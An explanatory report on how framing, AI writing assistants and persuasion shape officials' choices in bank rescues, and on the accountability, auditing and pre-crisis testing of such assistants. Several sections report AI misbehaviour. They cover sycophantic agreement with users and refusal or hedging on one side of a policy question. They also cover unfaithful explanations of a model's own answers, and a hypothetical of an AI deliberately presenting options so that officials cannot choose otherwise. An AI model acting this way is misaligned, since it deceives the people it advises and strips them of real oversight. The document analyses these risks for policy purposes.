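| Losses | Lose $400 billion | One-third chance of losing nothing, two-thirds chance of losing all $600 billion |

On average, every option saves $200 billion and loses $400 billion. An official may have a good reason to prefer certainty, for instance if losing everything would bring down other banks. But that reason applies equally to both rows, so it can't justify choosing certainty in one and the gamble in the other.

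Under prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further billion matters less to them than the one before. As a rough illustration, let a gain of x billion feel worth √x and a loss of x billion feel like −√x. Saving $200 billion for certain then scores 14.1 and the gamble scores 8.2 (a third of √600), so people would choose the certain option. Losing $400 billion for certain scores −20 and the gamble scores −16.3 (two-thirds of −√600), so they would choose the gamble.

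Real options rarely have equal averages, and when they differ, the wording can lead an official to choose the one with the worse average result. Under the same square-root scoring, an official who reads about gains would take a certain $200 billion over a 50% chance of saving all $600 billion, although the gamble would save $300 billion on average. An official who reads about losses would take an 80% chance of losing all $600 billion over a certain loss of $400 billion, although the gamble would lose $480 billion on average. The square root is an invented example, so these amounts only show how the mechanism works.

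### Politicians and civil servants

Experience in public life does not seem to protect people from this effect. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to such inconsistencies as other citizens. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) gave staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development a version with 12,000 people at risk. The table shows how many in each group chose the gamble. The parliamentary figures are estimates from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

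| Group | Number of people | Gamble, described as gains | Gamble, described as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 154 | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same countries | 1,557 | 36% | 71% |
| World Bank and aid department staff | 2,591 | 22% | 65% |

How the options were described changed the choice of roughly four in ten politicians and officials. The difference was smaller among the 29 Israeli politicians, at 16 percentage points, but that group is too small for us to learn much from it.

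The two versions Banuri and colleagues used were not quite equivalent. The version about gains said how many people each treatment would save but not that the others would die. Banuri and colleagues think this ambiguity should have made the gamble more attractive, so their result would understate the effect. But it could also have made the gamble less attractive, since "4,000 people will be saved" may sound like a minimum. A rescue memo that gives only the amount saved leaves the reader to guess what happens to the rest.

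The evidence is mixed on whether officials choose more consistently when they know they will have to defend the decision. In an experiment with 440 American local politicians, reminders of democratic accountability increased risk-taking only among those who wanted to run again (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019, *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*). In the three-country experiment, stressing accountability had no clear effect. The Federal Reserve and FDIC officials who voted in March 2023 were appointed, so the first result may apply more to elected finance ministers than to them.

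Banuri and colleagues gave the problem to 81 economists at a retreat, first alone and later in 39 pairs. Those who read the version describing deaths were 17% more likely to choose the gamble, and discussion did not reduce this difference either. However, both members of each pair had read the same version, as officials do when they discuss a single memo, so neither could tell the other that a different description existed.

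The same pairs did get better at reading data. In another task, staff saw a small table of results and were asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% answered correctly. When the same numbers were about the minimum wage, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing, and people made more mistakes when the right answer contradicted their political views. Discussion raised accuracy by 12%, though some of that may come from doing the task twice. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases* (2018) suggests that discussion helped more here than with the choice between certainty and a gamble because the table has a right answer that one colleague can show another.

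### How the question tilts the answer

An official's question to an AI assistant can frame the options before anyone has written a memo. If an official types "Explain why we need to protect all of SVB's depositors," a good assistant will write a strong case for protecting them, because that was the request. This becomes a problem if the official later treats the text as a balanced assessment, or forwards it to colleagues who never saw the question.

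Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when not asked to. An official who writes "I assume this won't spread beyond California?" reveals a belief, and a sycophantic assistant will produce reasons to support it. The simulated interest-rate committee shifted in a similar way when its members learned of a public demand that contained no economic news.

Agreement from an assistant that leans towards the user's view is weak evidence. Suppose a worried official thinks there is a 50% chance that a run will spread and asks two assistants whether it will. The first answers "yes" in 80% of cases where the run will spread and 20% where it won't, whatever the user seems to believe, so its "yes" should raise the official's estimate to 80%. The second leans towards the user's view. When the official sounds worried, it answers "yes" in 90% of cases where the run will spread and 60%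 where it won't. Its "yes" should raise the estimate only to 60%, even though the official sees the same answer from both.

If three officials with different opinions each consult a sycophantic assistant, all three may come to the meeting more certain of their opinions. They would then find it harder to agree, even though none had learned anything new about the banks.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which examines political writing in the Swedish election, argues that bias in an assistant's text depends on the user's words and also on the issue, the side the user asks it to argue, the language, the model and its provider's policies. A text in favour of stricter criminal penalties might emphasise victims or public order, and readers may respond differently to each. Similarly, a memo in favour of a guarantee could begin with unpaid staff or with the danger to other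 banks.

A system may also help with some kinds of text and refuse others. The Swedish paper describes how a system might write a policy discussion but refuse to write a short persuasive post, or write it in more neutral language. An assistant could similarly refuse or hedge when asked to argue for letting depositors lose money. The official would then get a vivid case for the rescue and a hedged one against it, and might wrongly conclude that the second case is hedged because the option is weak.

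### How the draft changes with the instructions

Small differences in the instructions can change a draft even when the user's opinion stays the same. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version for each person, who could edit it until it matched their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which one involved AI.

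The AI versions changed how readers saw the writers on all 29 qualities in the study. On the 20 qualities that readers scored from 0 to 100, the average shift was about 10 points when the model received only a numerical rating or bullet points. When it received the person's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. So the verb seems to matter, but less than how much of the person's own writing the model receives. For a crisis memo, this is a reason to give the assistant the staff's full analysis instead of a few notes.

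Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the order of the material matters. An assistant that reads the FDIC's report before the Treasury's might build its summary around the FDIC's concerns. Staff can check this by reversing the order and comparing the summaries.

Telling the assistant to preserve the user's position may not be enough. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to do so, which did not significantly reduce the models' tendency to make people's views seem more extreme. Scoring several drafts and selecting the least distorted one did reduce the distortion, but people were less willing to accept the result. Officials may likewise prefer the draft that overstates their case.

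### What the memo leads its reader to think

In the writing experiment, writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme with AI, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked in the bottom tenth for confidence gained 18.3 points on that measure, while those in the top tenth gained 2.6.

This could remove useful information from a memo, because an analyst's rough guess about contagion may sound almost as firm as a lawyer's reading of the statute.

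Staff might not correct AI drafts that exaggerate their views. In the experiment, members of the public writing about politics edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme changed neither figure. A Treasury official whose name is on the memo would presumably read it more carefully than these participants did.

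Which option is presented as the status quo also influences the choice. In another part of the three-country study, politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. When the first plan was labeled the status quo, 69% chose it, compared with only 34% when the second plan had that label.

In March 2023 a memo could have compared officials' options with at least two baselines. Imposing losses on uninsured depositors would have looked like a loss compared with the previous Wednesday, when all deposits still seemed safe, but like a gain for everyone whose deposits were insured compared with a collapse of many regional banks. Both comparisons are honest, but officials could no longer return to Wednesday, so it is most useful to compare the actions still available with each other.

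Mentioning money already spent can also act as a frame. The World Bank reports that its staff put the likelihood of continuing a failing $500 million project at 40% when it had used up 30% of the money, and at 49% when it had used up 70%. Politicians in the three-country study, however, were no more willing to extend a loan programme after a larger loss. A memo about a second rescue of the same bank should still show what the new money would achieve separately from what the government has already spent, because officials are deciding only whether to spend the new money.

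### The options that never appear

The list of options may itself be the most powerful frame. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that if an AI system presents one sensible option beside a potentially disastrous one, officials may have no real choice but to accept its advice. They add that a system might do this deliberately to prevent what it calculates to be a worse decision. In their view, the AI would then effectively be making the decision. They offer this as an argument and report no case of it happening.

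If a memo omits the best option, officials can check every figure in it and still choose a worse one. Suppose guaranteeing all deposits is expected to cost $30 billion, doing nothing $200 billion, and closing the failed bank under the ordinary rules while lending generously to the others $25 billion. If the memo lists only the first two, officials will probably choose the guarantee, which is expected to cost $5 billion more than the option they weren't shown.

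An assistant could omit the third option without any hidden plan. It might have found few precedents for that option, or the official's question might have mentioned only a guarantee. Human staff do similar things, sometimes deliberately. Banuri and colleagues note that policy professionals are often good at choosing sympathetic reviewers, setting the agenda of a meeting and burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes.

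### Text that persuades

Experiments also show how strongly AI can shift people's views when instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

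The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

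The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Readers could barely tell who was giving them false claims.

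An official may find a memo with 37 claims convincing because it makes so many. Knowing the subject helps people resist AI persuasion only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about public opinion but not about a bank rescue, where officials act on a memo the evening they receive it.

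These results probably overstate how much a memo would sway a minister. The participants were paid members of the public with no responsibility for the policy, and the AI could answer their objections one by one. A minister also has advisers who may disagree with the memo. But if one agency uses an assistant to argue its case and another doesn't, the first may win for reasons unrelated to the condition of the banks. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when both sides have the technology, power may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

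### Showing gains and losses together

The easiest remedy is to describe every option both ways. In the $600 billion example, officials would read that the first option saves $200 billion and loses $400 billion, and that the second has a one-third chance of saving everything and a two-thirds chance of losing everything. An assistant can add the missing half of each description in seconds, and staff can check that the two halves add up to the total.

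The argument for showing officials the same options described both as gains and as losses rests on logic. Someone who sees both descriptions at once can't prefer the certain option under one and the gamble under the other. This makes their choice consistent, but they may still pay more attention to the losses, so it doesn't make the choice neutral.

Two advisers could also read different versions before they talk. If each chose as the staff in Banuri and colleagues' experiment did, they would disagree about 58% of the time, compared with 34% if both read the gains version and 46% if both read the losses version. The extra disagreement would lead them to compare what they had read, which the pairs at the retreat had no reason to do. This approach takes more time than a memo with both descriptions, so it suits only the one or two choices that matter most.

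### Asking again in other words

Staff can ask the assistant the same question several times, each time in a new conversation so that it can't repeat its earlier answer. They can word the question neutrally, then as if they favoured a guarantee, then as if they opposed it, and they can also change the order of the options. If the recommendation changes with the wording, officials should know that before they rely on it.

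The answers all come from the same model, so they are not independent votes. If four out of five recommend a guarantee, staff learn more from finding out why the fifth differs than from counting the answers. The fifth may have used a lower estimate of contagion, which staff can check, or the model may only have responded to the tone of the question.

Even stable answers may be inaccurate. In the writing experiment, no two models shifted readers' impressions in significantly different directions on any quality, so a model from a second company may share the bias. Officials don't have time to read five full memos on a Sunday afternoon, so staff could ask each version for only a recommendation and the two figures that most influenced it.

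### A real "do nothing" option

Every memo should include the option of doing nothing beyond what the ordinary rules require. This makes it harder to present an intervention as the only responsible choice. But if that option is badly written, it creates the contrast that Danielsson and Uthemann warn about, where a sensible rescue appears beside the single line "allow the crisis to spread".

The option needs the same detail as the others. For SVB, that would have meant stating that insured depositors would get their money at once, that uninsured depositors would probably lose some of theirs, and that nobody knew how many other banks would face runs as a result. It would also have meant giving a range for that number, with the evidence behind it.

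The name of the do-nothing option also matters. The experiment with the two economic plans suggests that people favour whatever is labelled "status quo", so "do nothing" could attract undeserved support. In a country that has just rescued one bank, a second rescue might get the same advantage because it would seem like the status quo. A plain description such as "close the bank under the ordinary rules" avoids some of this bias.

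Requiring an option of this kind does not bring back the others the assistant left out. Staff could list the legally available actions themselves before consulting the assistant, then ask it to add to the list and explain why it rejects any of the actions. This would take a few minutes if the authority already keeps a list of its powers.

### Rival cases from separate drafters

Banuri and colleagues suggest "red teaming", in which some people are assigned to argue against a proposal, as one way to reduce bias, though they did not test it. Two members of staff could use an assistant in separate conversations, one to prepare the case for a guarantee and the other to prepare the case for the ordinary rules. Both should use the same checked figures, so that the cases differ only in their arguments.

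The number of claims seems to persuade people by itself, so both cases should have the same limit. A limit of twelve claims each would match the number the AI made when held to human length and speed. Checking the two cases' 24 claims would take about half an hour at the pace of the Federal Reserve's analysts, compared with an hour and a half for 74 claims.

Equal limits can make a clearly worse option look respectable, because an assistant can produce 12 polished claims for almost anything. Each drafter should therefore also name the strongest fact against their own case. If the two drafters disagree about the facts, officials should settle that before reading either argument.

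## Who answers for a decision shaped by machine advice?

Somebody has to defend a decision after it is made. For SVB and Signature that was the Treasury Secretary, and it would still have been her if an AI assistant had written all of her staff's advice. No known audit or court ruling concerns a financial rescue for which an assistant drafted the options. But reviews of decisions that people prepared show what an auditor or judge would ask, and an Australian scandal shows how a government can avoid answering for an automated error for years.

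### Authority, reasons, records and consequences

When people call an official "accountable," they may mean that the official has the legal authority to act, must give reasons, must keep records, or must bear the consequences. An AI assistant complicates each of these differently.

The law gives particular people the power to act, as the approvals needed in March 2023 illustrate. An assistant can't hold that power, but it can produce reasoning that an official signs without having worked it out themselves. Officials were signing human advisers' reasoning long before AI. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. The case was about formal hearings, so it applies to a bank rescue only by analogy. Under the Court's standard,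 a minister could use an AI-drafted memo if they considered the evidence behind it.

US courts generally judge an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency can't defend the action with a better argument produced later. But an assistant can write a convincing case for any option in seconds, including one that an official has already chosen for political reasons. The recorded reasons may then differ from the real reasons for the decision.

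The assistant's account of its own recommendation may also be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. The experiment used models from 2023 and ordinary test questions, so it shows only that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer.

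Staff may delete a chat, and asking the assistant again may not reproduce its advice. The vendor may replace the model within months, and even the same model can answer the same question differently. A saved copy of the output is therefore the only reliable evidence of what officials read.

A person who answers for a decision may lose office or have to pay damages. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assigned blame after events such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest person absorbs the blame even if they had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. After a failed rescue, that person could be the analyst who had 50 minutes to check the memo.

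### The audit of the SVB decision

After officials use the systemic risk exception, the Treasury Secretary must document the decision and notify the responsible committees of Congress within three days, and GAO reviews the decision. A newer law requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its supervision of the bank and widens GAO's review, according to a July 2026 update by the Congressional Research Service. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Green, 2025) had proposed that GAO report within 60 days of a decision and again 180 days later.

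GAO's main audit of the exception took 17 months, from August 2023 to January 2025. GAO read the agencies' analyses, their messages to one another and to outside firms, the two boards' recommendations and the Secretary's written determinations. It identified six reasons the regulators had recommended the exception: deposit outflows, pressure on banks' cash, reduced lending, disruption to companies, weaker market confidence and wider economic harm.

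Interviews filled gaps in the written record. Treasury staff told the auditors that they had met the Secretary often over the weekend, and Federal Reserve staff said they had drawn on economic theory and experience of earlier crises. An auditor can't interview an assistant in the same way. If asked in 2025 why it had called contagion likely in a 2023 draft, the assistant would generate a new explanation that might be unrelated to the old draft.

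The table shows what GAO could use in the real case and what else it would have needed if an assistant had drafted the options. The last column is inferred from GAO's method.

| Auditor's question | Evidence in the real case | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did officials know? | Bank filings, supervisors' data, notes of calls | Every document the assistant read, with the time |
| Where did the reasons come from? | Staff analyses and interviews | Prompts, drafts and later edits by staff |
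| Which alternatives did they consider? | Recommendations and memos | Options that the assistant or staff removed |
| Can anyone explain the analysis? | The staff who wrote it | Model version, settings and standing instructions |

These files would be small. Suppose staff and the assistant exchanged 2,000 messages over the weekend, averaging 3,000 words each with attachments, for a total of six million words, or about 40 megabytes of text. But an auditor reading 250 words a minute would need 400 hours to read them. Staff should mark the exchanges that fed into the memo and keep the rest in case the auditor doubts their selection.

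GAO could probably obtain whatever the regulators had saved. The US Code's *Title 31 Money and Finance* gives it access to records "of or used by" an agency it audits, and to the agency's contractors. That access might extend to logs on a vendor's computers, though nobody seems to have tested this. An authority may have told the vendor to delete prompts immediately to protect confidential data, in which case only the authority's own copy would survive.

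### Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds

Swiss judges have examined a crisis decision far more critically than GAO did. When UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse on 19 March 2023, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Such bonds exist to absorb losses, but investors expected shareholders to lose everything first. Credit Suisse's shareholders instead received compensation.

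About 3,000 investors appealed, in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that the bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which had not occurred because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's support had provided cash without directly affecting its capital. The court also found no law clear enough to justify such a serious interference with property.

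The Swiss government had amended an emergency ordinance that same day to authorise the write-off, but the court held the new article unconstitutional. FINMA had also argued that judges could not review its order because it was a political act of state security. The court rejected this argument outright, according to DLA Piper (2025).

The judgment reconstructs the day partly from emails, which finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* quotes. At 4:24 p.m. Credit Suisse urged FINMA not to order a write-off, arguing that it lacked cash but not capital. FINMA replied at 6:24 that it would go ahead. The government added the new article at 8 p.m., and FINMA issued the order at 10:01. So FINMA announced its intention about an hour and a half before one of its legal grounds existed. It also relied on the bond contract and older laws, so the timing doesn't prove that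 it found its reasons afterwards, but people can ask whether it did only because the records were time-stamped.

Older documents and public remarks mattered too. Years earlier, FINMA had approved bond terms with a narrower trigger than Swiss capital rules required. On the day of the rescue, Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, told the media it was "a commercial solution", and the judges cited her words as evidence that the government had no grounds for using emergency law.

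CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, a Swiss legal commentary, finds this reasoning too formal. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, but the market no longer trusted it, and the authorities believed it could not survive the weekend without a large capital injection. The realistic alternative was temporary nationalisation, which in the commentary's view would have required the same write-off.

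### If an assistant had drafted the Swiss options

The court's main objections would have applied no matter who drafted the options. The judges interpreted a contract, several statutes and the constitution, and a better memo could not have made up for the lack of a law.

An assistant might have detected the narrow trigger, since the BIS screening procedure compares bond terms with capital rules in this way. Its log would have become important evidence, because officials would have had to explain either why they went ahead despite a warning logged at midday or why they relied on a tool that missed the problem.

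A claimant could also have asked who made the decision. The court held that the government must judge whether the conditions for emergency action are met, and can't delegate that judgement to FINMA. CDBF disputes this, because the government adopted the ordinance itself and left FINMA to apply it, as in normal times. The court had no such objection to Credit Suisse's role, since the bank merely carried out the order as an administrative helper.

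By analogy, an assistant that collects figures is only a helper. But if the assistant wrote that the conditions for emergency law were met and ministers adopted the text three minutes later, a claimant could argue that no one with authority had made the judgement. To rebut this, the government would need minutes or edits showing that ministers had questioned the draft. This argument extends the ruling, and no Swiss court has applied it to AI.

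### Where the litigation stands

The ruling is not final. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS also appealed. The lower court has suspended the other cases until the Supreme Court decides. According to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, the appeal suspends the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

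The Supreme Court has supported the government in two related cases. It rejected a former shareholder's claim for damages and accepted in its written reasons that an emergency existed in March 2023 (Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026)). In September 2026 it also upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses, overturning the lower court. Neither decision settles the AT1 case. The bonus cuts were based on an article of the banking law written for that purpose, but the lower court found no such article for the bonds.

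Investors also sued Switzerland in the US, but in July 2026 an appeals court dismissed their claim for about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was therefore immune (SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*). A group of Japanese investors began international arbitration at the end of 2025.

Even if the bondholders win, it is unclear who would pay them. CDBF doubts that UBS is liable, because it followed an enforceable order, and thinks investors may have to claim against FINMA or the Swiss state. Their loss may also be smaller than the bonds' face value, because the bonds were trading at around 30% of face value before the weekend, which would be about 5 billion francs.

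A government may need its records years after it makes a decision. On 15 October 2026, India's Supreme Court restored 84 billion rupees of Yes Bank's AT1 bonds, which had lost all their value in the bank's 2020 rescue. Yes Bank, the central bank and the government have asked the court to reconsider (Mint's *Yes Bank AT-1 bondholders await dues as lender weighs SC verdict*). If an assistant had helped with that rescue, its vendor would probably have withdrawn the model years before the verdict.

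### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of automated government error, though it used fixed rules rather than a language model. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's benefit claims with their annual tax records. It averaged each person's yearly income over 26 fortnights, and if the average was higher than the income they had reported, it took this as a sign that they had claimed too much.

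Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The calculation counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. They then had to prove they didn't owe the money. The Federal Court of Australia later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

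A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging was inconsistent with the law. An early briefing to the minister included advice that the law would need to change, but ministers approved the scheme on the basis of a Cabinet proposal that indicated no change was necessary.

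The inquiry could trace this because officials had left emails, drafts and legal advice, and could be questioned in public. The formula was also simple enough for anyone to repeat years later. If an assistant had condensed the briefing and dropped the legal warning, investigators would have needed both versions and the instruction given to the assistant. An official who asked for "a shorter version" would bear a different responsibility for the omission than one who asked the assistant to remove the legal risks.

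Robodebt is relevant to a crisis because many people handled the scheme and each could point to someone else's approval. It is otherwise a poor model of a weekend rescue, since it ran for years and affected individual benefit claimants.

### What the rules for public bodies require

In the United States, the main guidance on federal agencies' use of AI is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025). It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on, for example, people's rights, access to credit or public safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who use them and provide human oversight.

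These duties might not apply to an assistant that drafts a rescue memo. The agency could say that the principal basis for the decision was the boards' recommendations and the Secretary's own judgement. The Federal Reserve Board already classifies none of its listed systems as high-impact. But if officials adopt a draft almost unchanged, the agency would struggle to argue that the draft was a minor input.

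The EU AI Act also reserves its strictest duties for uses on its high-risk list, such as credit scoring of individuals and decisions about public benefits. None of the list's eight areas explicitly covers emergency lending, bank guarantees or resolution, so an assistant that drafts options for a bank rescue would probably fall outside it. The EU has also delayed the main duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

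An authority could still follow the high-risk rules voluntarily. These rules require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output. They also require users to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for a crisis decision. FINMA, for example, is still defending its order more than three and a half years later.

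Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record describes the tool's purpose, data and human oversight. An assistant that shaped a Treasury rescue might qualify, but its record would describe the tool in general, not what it wrote on a particular day.

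### Officials' chat logs

A minister's prompts to an AI assistant can count as official information under freedom of information law. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT conversations from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

The prompts behind a rescue would be harder to obtain. The British act doesn't cover information that the Bank of England holds for operations to maintain stability by supporting financial institutions. It would cover a log at the Treasury, but the government could invoke exemptions for policy making or harm to the economy. In the United States, agencies can withhold internal deliberations and material on the condition of banks. Early publication could do harm, since a prompt that names the next weak bank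 might start a run on it.

Delaying publication would solve most of this. The authority could give the full log to its auditor at once and publish it a few years later, without the names of surviving banks. Officials may still avoid the approved assistant or phone one another instead. If the authority wants the logs to show what officials really asked, it should not treat every foolish question as misconduct.

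### Is a named official enough?

Many people would make one named human responsible for the decision. An official whose name is on the document has a reason to check it, and Congress knows whom to call. When several agencies take part, naming one official also keeps them from blaming each other. The arrangement has precedent, since ministers have always signed work they could not have produced themselves.

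On a stricter view, people are really responsible for a decision only if they can understand the advice and refuse it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it makes governments more comfortable with flawed systems. The experiments on doctors and time pressure support his first claim, though they tested other decisions.

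An official can reasonably be said to understand a decision if they can state the main reason for the chosen option, the best reason against it and the fact that would change their mind. They can't be required to know how a language model produces a sentence, because nobody can fully explain that. A Treasury Secretary could meet this standard without any technical knowledge, but not if they had only read the recommendation.

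An official may have the formal right to refuse an assistant's advice but no practical way to do so. One who receives a single draft at 6 p.m. for an announcement at 6:30 has nothing to put in its place. Careful records can add to the pressure to accept the advice, because an official who rejects it will be on record as having ignored a warning if the crisis spreads, while one who follows it can blame the assistant if it turns out to be wrong. Officials should therefore have to give reasons for accepting an important recommendation as well as for rejecting one.

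The law should keep naming an official, which is enough to establish who had the legal authority, but the name is a poor guide to who should bear the consequences. If an agency head bought the assistant, skipped the tests and left one analyst to check its work, the agency head deserves most of the blame, even though the analyst was the last to see the memo.

### Sharing out the losses

Policymakers who approve a rescue also decide who loses money, and accurate advice alone can't make that decision legitimate. The FDIC estimates that protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature cost $16.7 billion, which those depositors would otherwise have lost. It charged this to 110 banks that had large uninsured deposits, an average of about $152 million each. These banks hadn't failed, but Congress had already decided that the industry should pay and had told the FDIC to consider who benefited.

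In the AT1 case, the lower court treated the lack of such a decision as a central defect. Parliament had already passed rules for failing banks, and the judges held that the government could not set them aside. If an assistant had correctly calculated that cancelling the bonds was the cheapest way to save the banking system, the calculation would have helped show that the measure was useful. Bondholders could still have asked who had the right to impose the loss on them.

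The bonus ruling shows that a loss can be easier to defend when it has a clear legal basis and is proportionate. The law explicitly allowed the government to restrict bonuses at a bank that received state aid. The finance ministry cancelled them for the top level of management and cut them by 50% and 25% for the next two levels. The cuts averaged 68,000 francs, while the bankers' remaining cash pay in their last year averaged about 1.4 million (cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*). The Supreme Court found the reductions proportionate.

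An assistant could prepare a table showing what each group would lose under each option and which law permits that option. Elected leaders, or officials acting under a law those leaders passed, should decide which groups bear the losses. They should also explain the decision in their own words, since people who lose their savings will want to hear the reason from someone they can vote out or take to court.

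### What the vendor owes

The model's vendor is unlikely to pay for a failed rescue. Standard business terms commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. If an authority pays $2 million a year and bad advice contributes to a $500 million loss, the authority could recover at most 0.4% of the loss. It would also have to prove that the advice caused the loss, and the vendor would reply that an official had read the memo and was free to reject it. Formal human control can protect the vendor, much as Elish describes.

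Europe's new product liability rules change little here. They cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data. An investor whose bond became worthless, or a bank that had to pay a larger levy, would need another legal basis for a claim.

A central bank could negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability, but no vendor would sensibly cover a whole banking system's losses for the price of a software licence. The central bank could more realistically bargain for evidence, through a contract that requires the vendor to report known faults, give notice before changing the model, and keep the version used in a crisis available to auditors and courts for several years.

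## How can an authority test an assistant before it needs one?

An authority has to find out before a crisis whether a model's advice is any good in a bank rescue, because a contract can keep the model available for years but can't ensure that its advice is sound. No authority is known to have published such a test. An authority could combine backtests of language models, which researchers have run mostly on share prices, with the crisis exercises that financial authorities already hold. The case for combining them rests on argument, since nobody has tried it.

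### Backtests on old files

For SVB, staff could rebuild the file as it stood at 3 p.m. on Thursday 9 March 2023. It would contain the December balance sheet, Wednesday's announcement, the Moody's downgrade and the bank's report that deposits were stable. It would leave out the Federal Reserve's review, GAO's audit and every later news story. Staff would then ask the assistant the questions officials needed answered at that hour, such as how much the bank could borrow overnight and how likely it was to close on Friday. A second file could stop at noon on Sunday.

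The set should also include banks that lost deposits and survived without help. If every bank in the set failed, an assistant that always predicts failure would get a perfect score.

A harder problem is that a model may have read how the crisis ended. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove this advantage from trading tests on five large companies' shares. Their method finds a prompt that brings out what a model has memorised, then reduces the influence of that material on its answers. The method cut the most affected model's average returns by 67.1% over the period covered by its training data, so much of that model's apparent skill was probably memory. For the three larger models, it made little difference to returns in 2025, after that period.

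The effect of later knowledge can also be modest. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models on text up to a given year. In a trading test on news headlines, a model with later knowledge earned 33.0 basis points and one without it earned 28.3. An authority could give the SVB file to a model whose training text ends in 2022. But these models are much smaller than the ones behind leading assistants, so a good result would be weak evidence of how well the assistant that staff would use performs.

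According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), removing the bank's name only partly prevents a model from recalling the outcome, and tests on events after the model's training ended avoid this problem but cover a short period. The paper proposes a measure of recall, which adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to "up" and "down" for a share price. An authority could adapt this by asking the assistant whether a bank failed, without giving it any documents, and allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know". If "yes" and "no" together get 95% of the probability, the model probably recalls the outcome, so the case is a poor test of forecasting, but it can still test whether the assistant reads the documents correctly.

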